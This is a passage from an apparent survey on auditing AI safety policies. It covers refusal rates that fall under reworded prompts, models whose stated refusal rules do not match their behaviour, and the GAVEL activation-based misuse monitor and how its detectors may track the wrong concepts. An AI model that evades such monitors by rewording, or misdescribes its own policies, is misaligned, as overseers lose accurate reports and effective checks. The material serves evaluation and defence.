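| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.80 |

All four models had the same type of rule in only five categories. Models with the same rule could still behave differently. For example, all four stated an absolute refusal for dangerous advice about animals, but their scores in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

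GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of the reworded versions, which used slang, misspellings, other languages and similar changes. o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, refused 94% of the originals and 75% of the reworded versions. Some of this drop may be measurement error, because the first check looks for 48 refusal phrases and the paper's examples of these are all in English. A long refusal in Chinese might therefore be counted as help.

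The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks. GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama comes mostly from its 32 adaptive categories, and it seems that Mittal scored those on only the original prompts, about ten per category, without the reworded versions. With ten prompts per category, GPT-4.1's adaptive score of 0.636 would mean about 116 violations, close to the 113 or so that the paper reports. Mittal tested absolute and conditional rules on around 200 prompts per category, most of them reworded. GPT-4.1's lead on those rules is much smaller, with a score of 0.32 compared with 0.12 to 0.26 for DeepSeek and Llama.

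All the models, including o4-mini, ran on Microsoft's Azure service, and Mittal counts any request blocked by Azure's own filter as a refusal by the model. The score for o4-mini excludes its 13 opaque categories, where it typically declined to describe its policy. The judge model was DeepSeek-V3.1, which the paper describes as external although it is one of the four models under test. GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's classifications but classified 13 of o4-mini's absolute rules as opaque.

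A low score doesn't show whether the behaviour or the statement is at fault. The lowest scores were for religious proselytising, where DeepSeek and Llama said they always refuse and then wrote cheerful posts about Hinduism and Buddhism. These posts put nobody in danger, and the models had described themselves as stricter than they are, perhaps because they were asked about the category as a safety matter and pressed for a definite rule.

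### Why a list of principles doesn't settle a case

Suppose an auditor has a list that everyone accepts. Somebody still has to apply it, and two principles may point in opposite directions. Say a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Response A gives steps for using several household chemicals, and response B warns that some of them release toxic gas when mixed, and suggests a plunger. The list has two principles, with invented figures for how often each was right on past choices:

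| Principle | Past accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the response with practical steps | 62% | A |
| Select the response that warns of physical danger | 70% | B |

An executor is whatever turns the list of principles into a decision. One simple executor counts votes. Here each response gets one vote, so if ties go to the first response, it picks A. If the responses had appeared in the other order, it would have picked B, which has the warning about gas. Adding a third principle in favour of numbered lists could give A a two-to-one majority in either order, so a preference about layout would override the warning. Another executor follows the relevant principle with the best record, and picks B. The text of the principles doesn't determine which executor is correct.

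Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice of executor matters. They compared both of these executors, two kinds of decision-tree method, and a language model that reads the whole list and chooses. With principles from the original Inverse Constitutional AI method, the language model and the majority vote made the same decision in 73% of new pairs. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. If their errors were unrelated, two executors with those success rates would agree about 53% of the time, so the list does constrain the decision, but in 27% of pairs the decision depended on which of the two was used.

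Clifford and colleagues also improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others after looking at cases where they failed. Many of the new principles include exceptions; one is to give specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity". Agreement between the two executors rose to 78%, and the majority vote came within a percentage point of the language model's accuracy. This is encouraging because anyone can recheck a count of votes. The language model's small advantage with the original list probably came from its own criteria for good responses, which were not in the principles.

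A majority vote is no easier to read as a decision tree. A tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote over 29 principles needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 end points, whereas one that checks the principles in order of priority needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to express priority rules, even if the choices came from weighing many minor considerations.

Even the votes depend on which model applies the principle. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same response about 73% of the time (72.2% for the original principles and 73.0% for the improved ones). A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues emphasise the gap between models, but the 81% seems at least as important, because it means a single model disagreed with itself about seven-tenths as often as two different models disagreed with each other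 (19% against 27%).

Different lists can reproduce the choices about equally well. On one dataset, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini produced lists that reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. DeepSeek's list put more weight on relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini's put more on practical advice and inviting further discussion. An auditor who saw only one list would be too sure of what the annotators wanted. All these comparisons concern general preferences, and agreement might be higher on obvious dangers.

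### When the rule makes no difference to the verdict

Instead of inferring a policy, a company can write one and give it to a language model with each case. The log then contains both a rule and a verdict, but this doesn't establish that the rule produced the verdict. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it did, using 20 sets of rules that included privacy law, financial regulation and the policies of online platforms. The study kept each case the same and either deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not".

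| Model | Accuracy with the real rule | Verdicts changed: deleted | Swapped | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Llama Guard's row is weak evidence about guard models in general, because Sadhu and colleagues put regulations into a slot designed for the model's own list of harms. The model output "compliant" nearly every time.

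The results in the other four rows are harder to dismiss. Without any rule, these models were still right in 87.5% to 91.6% of cases, so the case descriptions must often reveal the answer. Most people could guess that a hospital shouldn't sell patient records without looking up the law. A model that reaches the correct verdict this way isn't applying the rule. Negation is the most informative of the three changes because reversing an obligation should reverse the verdict in any case that depends on it, but the verdict rarely reversed.

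The standard prompt partly explains this, because it included only the first 300 characters of each rule and so sometimes omitted the relevant clause. A second prompt included the full rule and an instruction to quote the relevant clause before answering. It didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where verdicts had seemed least sensitive to the rule, and it lowered Qwen's by 2.8 percentage points. But the general-purpose models were already highly accurate on those cases, so they had little room to improve.

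Sadhu and colleagues also looked separately at cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For the four general-purpose models, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts. But 67% to 72% would have changed even if the answers before and after the swap were unrelated, given how often each model answered "compliant" in each condition. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its chance rate, so Sadhu and colleagues are too generous in concluding that models follow the rule closely when they need it.

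The type of case also matters. In a dataset of contract excerpts, the "rule" is a claim that the excerpt may or may not support. On this dataset, the three changes altered 32% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts on average, and its accuracy was 79%. A claim is hard to judge without reading it, so these cases are a much better test of whether the model uses the rule than cases where the answer is obvious.

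### What an auditor can infer

A constitution inferred from choices is evidence about whoever made the choices. An auditor can use it to look for problems in training data, such as a preference for long answers, before anyone trains a model on it. A model trained on that data may learn something else, so to describe the model, the auditor should infer a constitution from the model's own choices. The absence of a principle about weapons doesn't show that the annotators or the model ignored weapons, because the subject may have been too rare in the data to produce one.

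Engineers can use rules that summarise a guard model to design tests. For example, if a rule links violent words in recipes to a harmful verdict, an engineer can write fifty such recipes and count how many the guard model blocks. But the rules match too few of the guard model's verdicts on mixed material to replace it, or to be used to explain to a user why it blocked a particular message.

An auditor should check a model's account of its own rules against its behaviour, using reworded requests as well as the originals. A high consistency score doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model whose stated policy is to help with everything, and which does so, would score 1.0. Absolute statements are very useful to an auditor because a single response can prove them false. "It depends on the context" is much harder to disprove, though it sounds more thoughtful. The auditor should ask which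 contexts matter, then collect both requests that the model should accept according to its answer and requests that it should refuse.

If a company supplies the rule itself, the auditor should ask how the verdicts change when the rule is deleted and when it is negated, on cases where the answer isn't obvious without it. This matters most when the company is about to change its policy, because if the verdicts came from the model's general sense of what is acceptable, the log will show the new policy but the decisions will stay the same. For any policy that a model applies, the file should also name the model and version, include the full prompt, and explain how conflicts between principles are resolved, because the same words can produce a different decision when a different model applies them.

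## Tying the symbols to what the network detects

A rule such as "refuse if the model is threatening someone" needs a concept detector for threats. Some detectors take the same input as the network, and others take the network's activations, the numbers its units produce when processing an input. In both cases, a person names the predicate, but training determines what the detector responds to, so the name may not match what it detects.

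### Four sources of truth values

In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each named concept, and the later layers or rules receive only that layer's output. People label the training examples with the concepts, for example by marking each road image for pedestrians and red lights. They can then check fairly directly whether a unit's name fits by comparing its output with labels on new images. They can also set the unit's value by hand and see whether the verdict changes. The drawback is that labeling takes a lot of work.

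A probe can add a predicate to a network that already exists. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, describe a simple version that uses the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

Suppose each text produces just two activations. Threatening texts average (4, 1) and harmless texts average (1, 2), so v, the difference between them, is (3, −1). A text with activations (a, b) scores 3a − b. The two averages score 11 and 1, so a reasonable threshold is the midpoint, 6. A new text with activations (4, 2) scores 10 and counts as a threat.

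If all the threatening examples also demanded money, v might measure talk of money rather than threats, and the probe would still do well on more examples of the same kind. To find out whether the network uses the information the probe detects, engineers can add v to the activations or subtract it while the network runs, and see whether the network makes more or fewer threats.

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and people then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and may never find the concept that a policy needs. The name is also a guess from a sample, because someone who has read only the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly doesn't know what the thousand that activate it more weakly look like.

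The option that requires the least labeling is to label only the final verdicts. People write the rules, and the network learns whatever concepts make the rules produce the correct verdicts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what can go wrong, reports that most systems of this kind learn without concept labels. The concepts then get their names from the rules, and correct verdicts are the only evidence that the names fit.

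### GAVEL

Rozenfeld and colleagues used detectors trained on labelled texts to apply written rules to a language model's activations. Their system, GAVEL, works in six steps:

1. Name the elements. There are 23 "cognitive elements": seven instructions to the user (such as clicking a link or sending money), three tasks (such as creating content), six behaviours (such as threatening or posing as a human) and seven topics (such as tax).
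2. Write example texts. GPT-4.1 wrote hundreds of short texts for each element. One for threats warns that the reader will regret not paying.
3. Collect activations. The monitored model receives each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising it. A program records the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model then writes.
4. Train a detector. A small network learns to estimate, from five tokens at a time, the probability that each element is present.
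5. Gather presence. An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold at any token in a window, which is normally the whole conversation.
6. Apply the rules. Each rule combines elements with "and", "or" and "not", and specifies a response, such as a refusal.

The detectors were more accurate with the instruction in step 3 than when the texts were run through the model without it. The rules caught 95.5% of misuse on average when the detectors read the output of the model's attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. They caught 82.3% when the detectors read activations from another part of each layer.

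In the notation of the runway rules, the phishing rule is

```
phishing :- create_content, click.
phishing :- create_content, provide.
phishing :- create_content, personal_information.
```

Suppose a user asks for an email to a bank's customers, and the model writes one that tells them to click a link and confirm their card number. The detector finds `create_content` throughout the email and `click` near the end. Both stay on the list of present elements, so the first line of the rule holds and the system refuses.

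Rozenfeld and colleagues give this rule both as a formula and in words, and the two versions differ. The formula uses `provide` (telling the user to supply information), but the worded version uses "grant" (telling the user to give permission or access). An email that asks staff to approve remote access to their computers matches the worded version but might not trigger the formula. An auditor needs to see the version that the program runs.

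The rule also has no variables, so nothing connects the click to the content. If the model writes a poem in its first reply and tells the user to click "Save" in its tenth, the rule holds. It also holds for a charity newsletter with a donation link. Such a rule should raise many false alarms, but the rate was about 0% on 500 harmless conversations chosen to resemble phishing. Few of those conversations may have contained links or requests, or the `click` detector may respond to something narrower than its name suggests, such as pressure to click. In the second case, the system would be more useful, but the rule would describe it poorly.

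### What GAVEL's results show

The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. With Mistral-7B as the monitored model, GAVEL's average AUC (the chance that a random misuse conversation scores higher than a random harmless one) was 0.99. Its average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged, was 0.96. Since GAVEL gave almost no false alarms, that balanced accuracy means it caught about 92% of the misuse.

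The most useful comparison is with a detector that also read activations but learned the nine kinds of misuse directly, without elements or rules. Its balanced accuracy was 0.92, and it gave false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations that resembled phishing. Splitting misuse into elements therefore seems to help, mainly by reducing false alarms.

AUC requires a graded score, and GAVEL uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the elements that a rule requires. This score can drop only moderately when one required element has a low probability, although Rozenfeld and colleagues say that it drops sharply if any required element is missing. For example, if two elements have probability 0.9 and a third has 0.1, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.43. With a low threshold, the score could trigger alarms for conversations that don't satisfy the rule.

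A bigger concern is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the misuse conversations and the texts that trained the detectors, so the detectors may have partly learned how GPT-4.1 writes a threat. GPT-5 checked the conversations, but that doesn't ensure that they resemble what human scammers write. Tests on text from other sources provide some evidence that GAVEL works more widely. Using elements and rules that a companion tool wrote automatically, it detected 97% of the samples from one benchmark of political risk and about 94.5% of those from ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, although ToxiGen was also written by a machine.

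The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was 8.8% for UltraChat, a collection of instructional chats, and 0.8% for a collection of everyday dialogues. The difference may arise because four of the nine rules require `create_content`, and people often ask assistants to write things. At 8.8%, a service with 100,000 such chats a day would get 8,800 false alarms. The rates for harmless conversations on related subjects are uncertain, because the main results give 0% for both racism and online shopping scams, while a comparison elsewhere in the paper gives 9% and 14% for what seems to be the same method.

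The example texts and rules also worked with Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, although smaller or weaker models sometimes had noisier activations. Only the text carries over between models, and each model needs its own activations and detector, so a good result on Mistral is weak evidence that `threaten` means the same thing on Gemma.

The language test, which used one model, is better evidence that the detectors respond to meaning. All the example texts were in English, but the rules also worked on conversations in Spanish and Mandarin. Across four kinds of misuse, GAVEL caught 86% to 100% of cases in English, 95% to 97% in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%. A detector that had only memorised English phrases couldn't do this. However, a detector that passes this test could still confuse two ideas that tend to occur together in every language, such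 as threats and demands for money.

### Right verdicts from the wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut, where the concepts satisfy the rules but don't match their names, needn't cause a single wrong verdict. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate this with a car that follows two rules:

```
stop :- red_light.
stop :- pedestrian.
```

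Suppose the network learns from images labelled only "stop" or "go", and its `red_light` detector ends up responding to pedestrians while its `pedestrian` detector responds to red lights. The swap causes no mistakes on the road, because both predicates lead to the same verdict.

Now an ambulance service reuses the detectors with a rule that lets its vehicles pass red lights in an emergency:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
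stop :- red_light, not emergency.
```

| In the scene | Swapped network reports | Verdict, normal driving | Verdict, emergency | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | `pedestrian` | stop | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | `red_light` | stop | go | stop |
| Both | Both | stop | stop | stop |

Because `pedestrian` actually tracks red lights, an ambulance in an emergency waits at an empty crossing when the light is red and drives at a pedestrian when it isn't. The old and new rules are both correct. A proof that the ambulance always stops when `pedestrian` is true would also be correct, but it would only show that the ambulance stops at red lights.

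The general condition is short. Let g be what is really in a scene, α(g) what the detectors report, and β the verdict that the rules give. There is a reasoning shortcut if α misreports at least one kind of scene but

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every kind of scene in the training data. In other words, the detectors can misreport a scene in any way that doesn't change the verdict.

The car faces four kinds of scene. Only one leads to "go", so the detectors must report that one correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the detectors can report each of them as any of those three without changing the decision. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to report the scenes that always produce the right decision, and 26 of them are shortcuts. More images don't rule out the shortcuts, because all 27 fit even a training set that covers every kind of scene.

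The same check shows that GAVEL's test gives little evidence about what some of its elements detect. The detectors for buying, downloading, going somewhere, granting access and sending money appear in only two of the nine rules, always as alternatives in the same list. Shuffling those five detectors would therefore not change any rule's verdicts. A complete swap is unlikely because GAVEL learned its elements from labelled texts, but the misuse results provide no further evidence against one.

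A program can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to list every way of assigning names to a network's outputs that satisfies the rules. If the intended assignment is the only one, a network that learns to satisfy the rules will have outputs that match their intended names.

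They also prove that checking for swaps is not enough. Their example uses numbers, but a traffic light illustrates the same point. Suppose the only rule is that the light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Swapping any two colours breaks this rule, so a check for swaps finds no shortcut. But a network that calls red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" still follows the rule, even though it gets every name wrong. The full check can be slow for large rule sets, because deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

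Most of their analysis assumes that a network never gives two outputs the same name, which can hide a problem. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a network that learns to read digits from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network can satisfy all four by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but also by reading them as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2. Both wrong readings give two different digits the same name, so requiring a separate name for each digit rules them out. An ordinary network has no such restriction. The solver can also search without the assumption, which seems safer.

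Takemura and Inoue describe another way a network can obey a rule without learning its concepts. They withhold all labels for the digit 6 and instead give the network the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down image. Similarly, a network whose only training signal about pedestrians was "if there is a pedestrian, brake" could obey by never reporting a pedestrian. They report that connecting each network output to exactly one logical statement significantly reduced both problems in tests with digits, though road scenes are much harder.

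### Remedies and their limits

Adding the ambulance rule to the training shows how a second task helps. Suppose the network learns from both normal driving and emergencies, and an emergency doesn't affect what its detectors report about the road. Only a scene with a red light and no pedestrian means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, so the detectors have to report it correctly. Scenes with a pedestrian mean "stop" in both cases, so the detectors can still confuse those that have a red light with those that don't. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 ways to report the scenes, one of which is correct, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. The remaining three all involve missing or inventing a red light when there is a pedestrian, which is harmless under these rules but could cause harm under a different set.

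A second task can easily fail to rule out every shortcut. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. They say that also training it on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the intended reading of the digits. But a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets the same sum and product, so at least one shortcut survives. Training the network to identify the larger digit as well would remove it. If experts on shortcuts can miss one in an example with four digits, anyone writing a real rule set should probably use a solver to look for them.

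Sometimes an extra rule is enough. If the rule is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, the swapped network breaks it whenever a pedestrian crosses while the cars have a green light. This needs no labels, but the training data has to include such scenes, and somebody has to think of the rule.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In an example by Takemura and colleagues, a network has to identify four digits, each from 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight assignments with no repeated digit satisfy the rules. Labeling the first digit as 0 leaves two of them, and labeling either middle digit as well leaves only one.

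Images are harder because each label covers only one picture, so a flexible network can get the labelled pictures right and others wrong. People may have to label every combination of concepts to rule out every shortcut, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Labels from another AI model take less human effort, but they include that model's mistakes.

Marconato and colleagues summarise whether various remedies removed every shortcut in published tests. "No" in this table means some shortcuts remained, but the remedy may still have removed many.

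| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Two visual logic tasks | Driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| A few labelled examples of each concept, used as reference points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Further tasks | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Encouraging the network to use all the concepts | Not tested | Not tested | No |

The driving column is discouraging because it is the only one about safety and it has no successes. It also shows how many of the successes come from digits, where each image contains one clear object and the arithmetic is strict.

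If shortcuts remain, a system can at least report which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains several sets of detectors and encourages them to use different concepts while still giving correct verdicts. Suppose one set in the car is correct and another swaps pedestrians and red lights. For a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, the first outputs `pedestrian` and the second outputs `red_light`. Averaging them gives each predicate a probability of 0.5, so the user knows not to rely on either. Both sets give the same output for green lights, so that concept keeps a high probability.

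However, if the system treats the two probabilities of 0.5 as independent, it calculates a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present. It then outputs "stop" with a probability of only 0.75, even though both sets of detectors indicated with certainty that the car should stop. To avoid this error, the system has to keep each set's reports together. A newer method, NeSyDM, does this with a single model that fills in the concepts step by step. Marconato and colleagues say that it does at least as well as bears at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

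These estimates show people where labels would be most useful, but they don't remove any shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that using the estimates takes fewer labels than using an ordinary system's confidence, which is often high even for badly learned concepts. For bears, five to ten sets of detectors were enough in practice. Agreement among them doesn't prove that a concept is right, because they could all have learned the same wrong one.

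### A test for one predicate

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a car's `pedestrian` detector really detects pedestrians. The auditor should start with a written definition of a pedestrian, because people will disagree about cyclists pushing their bikes and passengers getting out of a taxi. The definition should settle such cases before anyone sees the detector's output. The test then has four parts.

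1. Labelled cases. Collect scenes with a pedestrian only, a red light only, both and neither, and report the errors for each group separately, for the same reason as with fidelity. If 900 of 1,000 scenes contain either both or neither, a detector that responds only to red lights is right about pedestrians 90% of the time. With 300 independent scenes in a group and no errors, the bound of 3/n from the fidelity tests puts the error rate for similar scenes below about 1%.
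2. Near misses. Include things that resemble pedestrians but aren't, such as statues, people on posters and passengers visible through a bus window. Also include pedestrians who look unusual, such as a wheelchair user, a child behind a parked car or somebody lying in the road. For GAVEL's `threaten`, near misses would include a model that quotes a threat in order to report it, and an indirect threat with no violent words.
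3. Interventions. Edit the pedestrian out of an image, leave everything else alone, and check that the detector changes its answer. Then put the pedestrian back and change the light from red to green, which should make no difference. Next, keep the image fixed and set the detector's output by hand. If the car's decision doesn't change in a scene where the rules say it should, the car isn't using the predicate in the way the rules describe.
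4. Changed conditions. Repeat the first three parts at night, in rain, in another city and with another camera. For a detector that reads a language model, change the language, the length of the conversation and above all the author. GAVEL passed a language test, but conversations written by people would be a more useful test than further ones by GPT-4.1.

Before testing, the auditor should set separate pass marks for misses and false alarms, based on the rule that uses the predicate. A detector that often mistakes posters for people may be acceptable in a rule that slows the car, but not in one that makes it brake hard on a motorway. The auditor should repeat the test after any change to the network's weights, because the activations the detector reads may have changed.

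A detector that fails under one name can sometimes be used under another. If it responds reliably to anything shaped like a person, including statues and posters, it can be recorded as `person_shape`. If it doesn't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, it can be recorded as `reason_to_stop`. That name is accurate, but the symbol can't support a rule that lets an ambulance pass red lights while still requiring it to stop for pedestrians.

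## Documenting the rules so that people can use them

Once the predicates have accurate names, other people have to read the rules and decide whether to rely on them. Researchers who write about formal rules often assume that people can do this.

### Can people tell whether rules are safe?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults and a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of constraints in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for measured quantities and time limits. For each, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the constraints would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

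Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the constraint sets were valid, meaning that every plan they permitted would win, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants' errors were also mostly dangerous ones, in which they accepted constraints that allowed blue to lose. They misjudged such constraints more often than not, although they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

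Some participants saw a given set of constraints as a formula, some as English text and some as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English. The English version only replaced each symbol with words, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate people would be with an explanation written by somebody who understood the constraints. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. This is a reason to give less weight to the ratings from Ma and colleagues' practitioners, who rated rules as easy to understand.

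Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes a system interpretable, and found 25. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none of the 25 tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three permitted routes that won before answering "valid", or one permitted route that lost before answering "invalid". A program told one of these two groups whether each route really was permitted.

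Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This isn't comparable with the earlier 45%, because there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. The group that drew no routes scored 62%, and the other two scored 66% and 67%. The difference wasn't significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. Drawing the routes roughly doubled the time people took.

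Even drawing the routes correctly didn't always help. In the group that got no feedback, when the constraints were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that were permitted. They had probably found three permitted routes that won and concluded that all the others would too.

### When learned rules help and when they harm

Experiments on learned logic programs are more encouraging, at least for short rules. The computer scientist Donald Michie called a learning program "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether an ILP system could do this. They showed students facts and examples from an invented branch of chemistry, in which the hidden rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent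 of Y".

Only one of the 22 students who looked for the rule found it. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers on seven questions about new cases. After they saw the rules the ILP system had learned, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Practice can't explain most of this gain, because a second group, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33. All these students already knew some logic and Prolog, the programming language of the rules.

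Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. The two-move rule is to make a move that leaves you with two open pairs and your opponent with none.

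One study compared 29 people who saw these explanations with 29 who didn't. The explanations helped in positions that could be won in two moves and made no clear difference in one-move positions. In three-move positions, people did worse after reading them.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to take in and easier to apply than working out the answer directly. The one-move rule saves no effort. The three-move rule has seven clauses in full, and participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested they could manage two to four. The explanation seems plausible, but the researchers estimated the limit from the same people whose results it is supposed to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

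Longer rules may be easier to understand if people learn the parts in order of increasing complexity. Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that presenting concepts in this order helped beginners learn a method for sorting lists.

More recently, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, an ILP system learned how to choose the most informative test for a faulty circuit, and language models explained its rules in English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated these explanations above templates that experts had written for earlier studies. But people who read the language models' explanations did no better than people who had learned from examples alone. Short explanations by experts did help, though only for people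 who had started out well. The researchers call the results exploratory.

The ratings also did not reflect a more basic problem. Experts checked the top-rated explanations for one of the three tasks and found that several did not account for the structure of the circuit, which was a critical error.

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning, reports that studies with human subjects are scarce.

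### Why the results differ

Muggleton and colleagues asked students to apply a rule to particular cases, whereas the Lincoln Laboratory teams asked participants whether every plan that a set of constraints permits is safe, which is far harder. If a player has four possible moves at each of 30 steps, there are up to 4³⁰ routes, or about a billion billion. A reader can easily tell whether the runway rule gives a warning in a particular scene, but to tell whether it misses any dangerous scene, the reader has to think of scenes that nobody has described.

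Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of an older study gives this explanation some support. In that study, people who knew temporal logic judged whether a single run obeyed a formula, and they were right more often than the capture-the-flag players. But they also had training and only two possible answers to choose from, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

The evidence on rule length is mixed. The three-move rule was too long to help, but Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length or nesting. Their constraints had 17 to 49 symbols, so perhaps even the shortest were too hard for this task.

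A short rule isn't necessarily easy to understand, either. In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students read small programs about family relations. They had the most trouble with the recursive definition of an ancestor, and only 32 worked out what it meant. The recursive `within` rule for a knife on a plate in a microwave has the same structure.

Familiar words seem to help somewhat. Students who could name the relation a program defined also answered more questions correctly. For the ancestor program, they scored 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Muggleton and colleagues note that people could instead be finding the name because they can already follow the program. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since the chemistry students did well with terms they had never seen.

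The studies also measured success against different standards. Learned rules can be much better than a few examples and still not be clear enough for a safety review.

### What an entry should contain

Readers judge particular cases better than whole rules, so each rule's entry should include a case that triggers a warning, a similar-looking case that doesn't, and a dangerous case that the rule misses. The third is needed because participants overlooked this kind of failure. The rule's author may not be the best person to find such a case. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for edge cases professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and having programs generate such cases automatically.

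A rule's entry needs the exact rule for the program and an explanation for people. The explanation should do more than translate the symbols word for word. A language model can draft it, but an expert should check it against the formula. The entry should also specify which version takes priority if the two differ, as the formula and the worded version of GAVEL's phishing rule did.

Each predicate needs a definition that settles borderline cases. If a detector supplies the predicate, the documentation should also give the detector's version. A recursive rule needs an example worked through step by step. If one rule uses a predicate that another rule defines, the simpler rule should come first.

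A reader also needs to know where the rule came from, how many cases support it, and whether it makes the decisions or describes a separate network. If it describes a network, the entry should give the rule's fidelity to the network separately for hazards and safe cases. The entry should also include known exceptions and false alarms, a version number, and the name of someone responsible for the rule.

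### An entry for the runway rule

This entry imagines an airport that uses the crossing rule from World2Rules in its alarm system. A dagger (†) marks details invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | `collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).` |
| Plain reading | Warn if one aircraft is crossing a runway while another is landing on it. If this differs from the formula, the formula takes priority.† |
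| Role | The alarm system applies this rule to facts from the airport's sensors.† |
| Warning | Flight A is crossing runway 1 while flight B is landing on runway 1. |
| No warning needed | Flight A is crossing runway 2, which is parallel to runway 1, while flight B is landing on runway 1. |
| Dangerous, but no warning from this rule | Flight A is crossing runway 1 while flight B is taking off from it. A fuel truck is crossing runway 1 while flight B is landing. |
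| `landing_runway(A,R)` | Aircraft A is on final approach to R and within two nautical miles of it, or has touched down on R and not yet left it.† |
| `cross_runway(A,R)` | Part of aircraft A is past the holding line of R, and A is neither landing on R nor taking off from it.† |
| Runway names | Each strip has one name, whichever end is in use.† |
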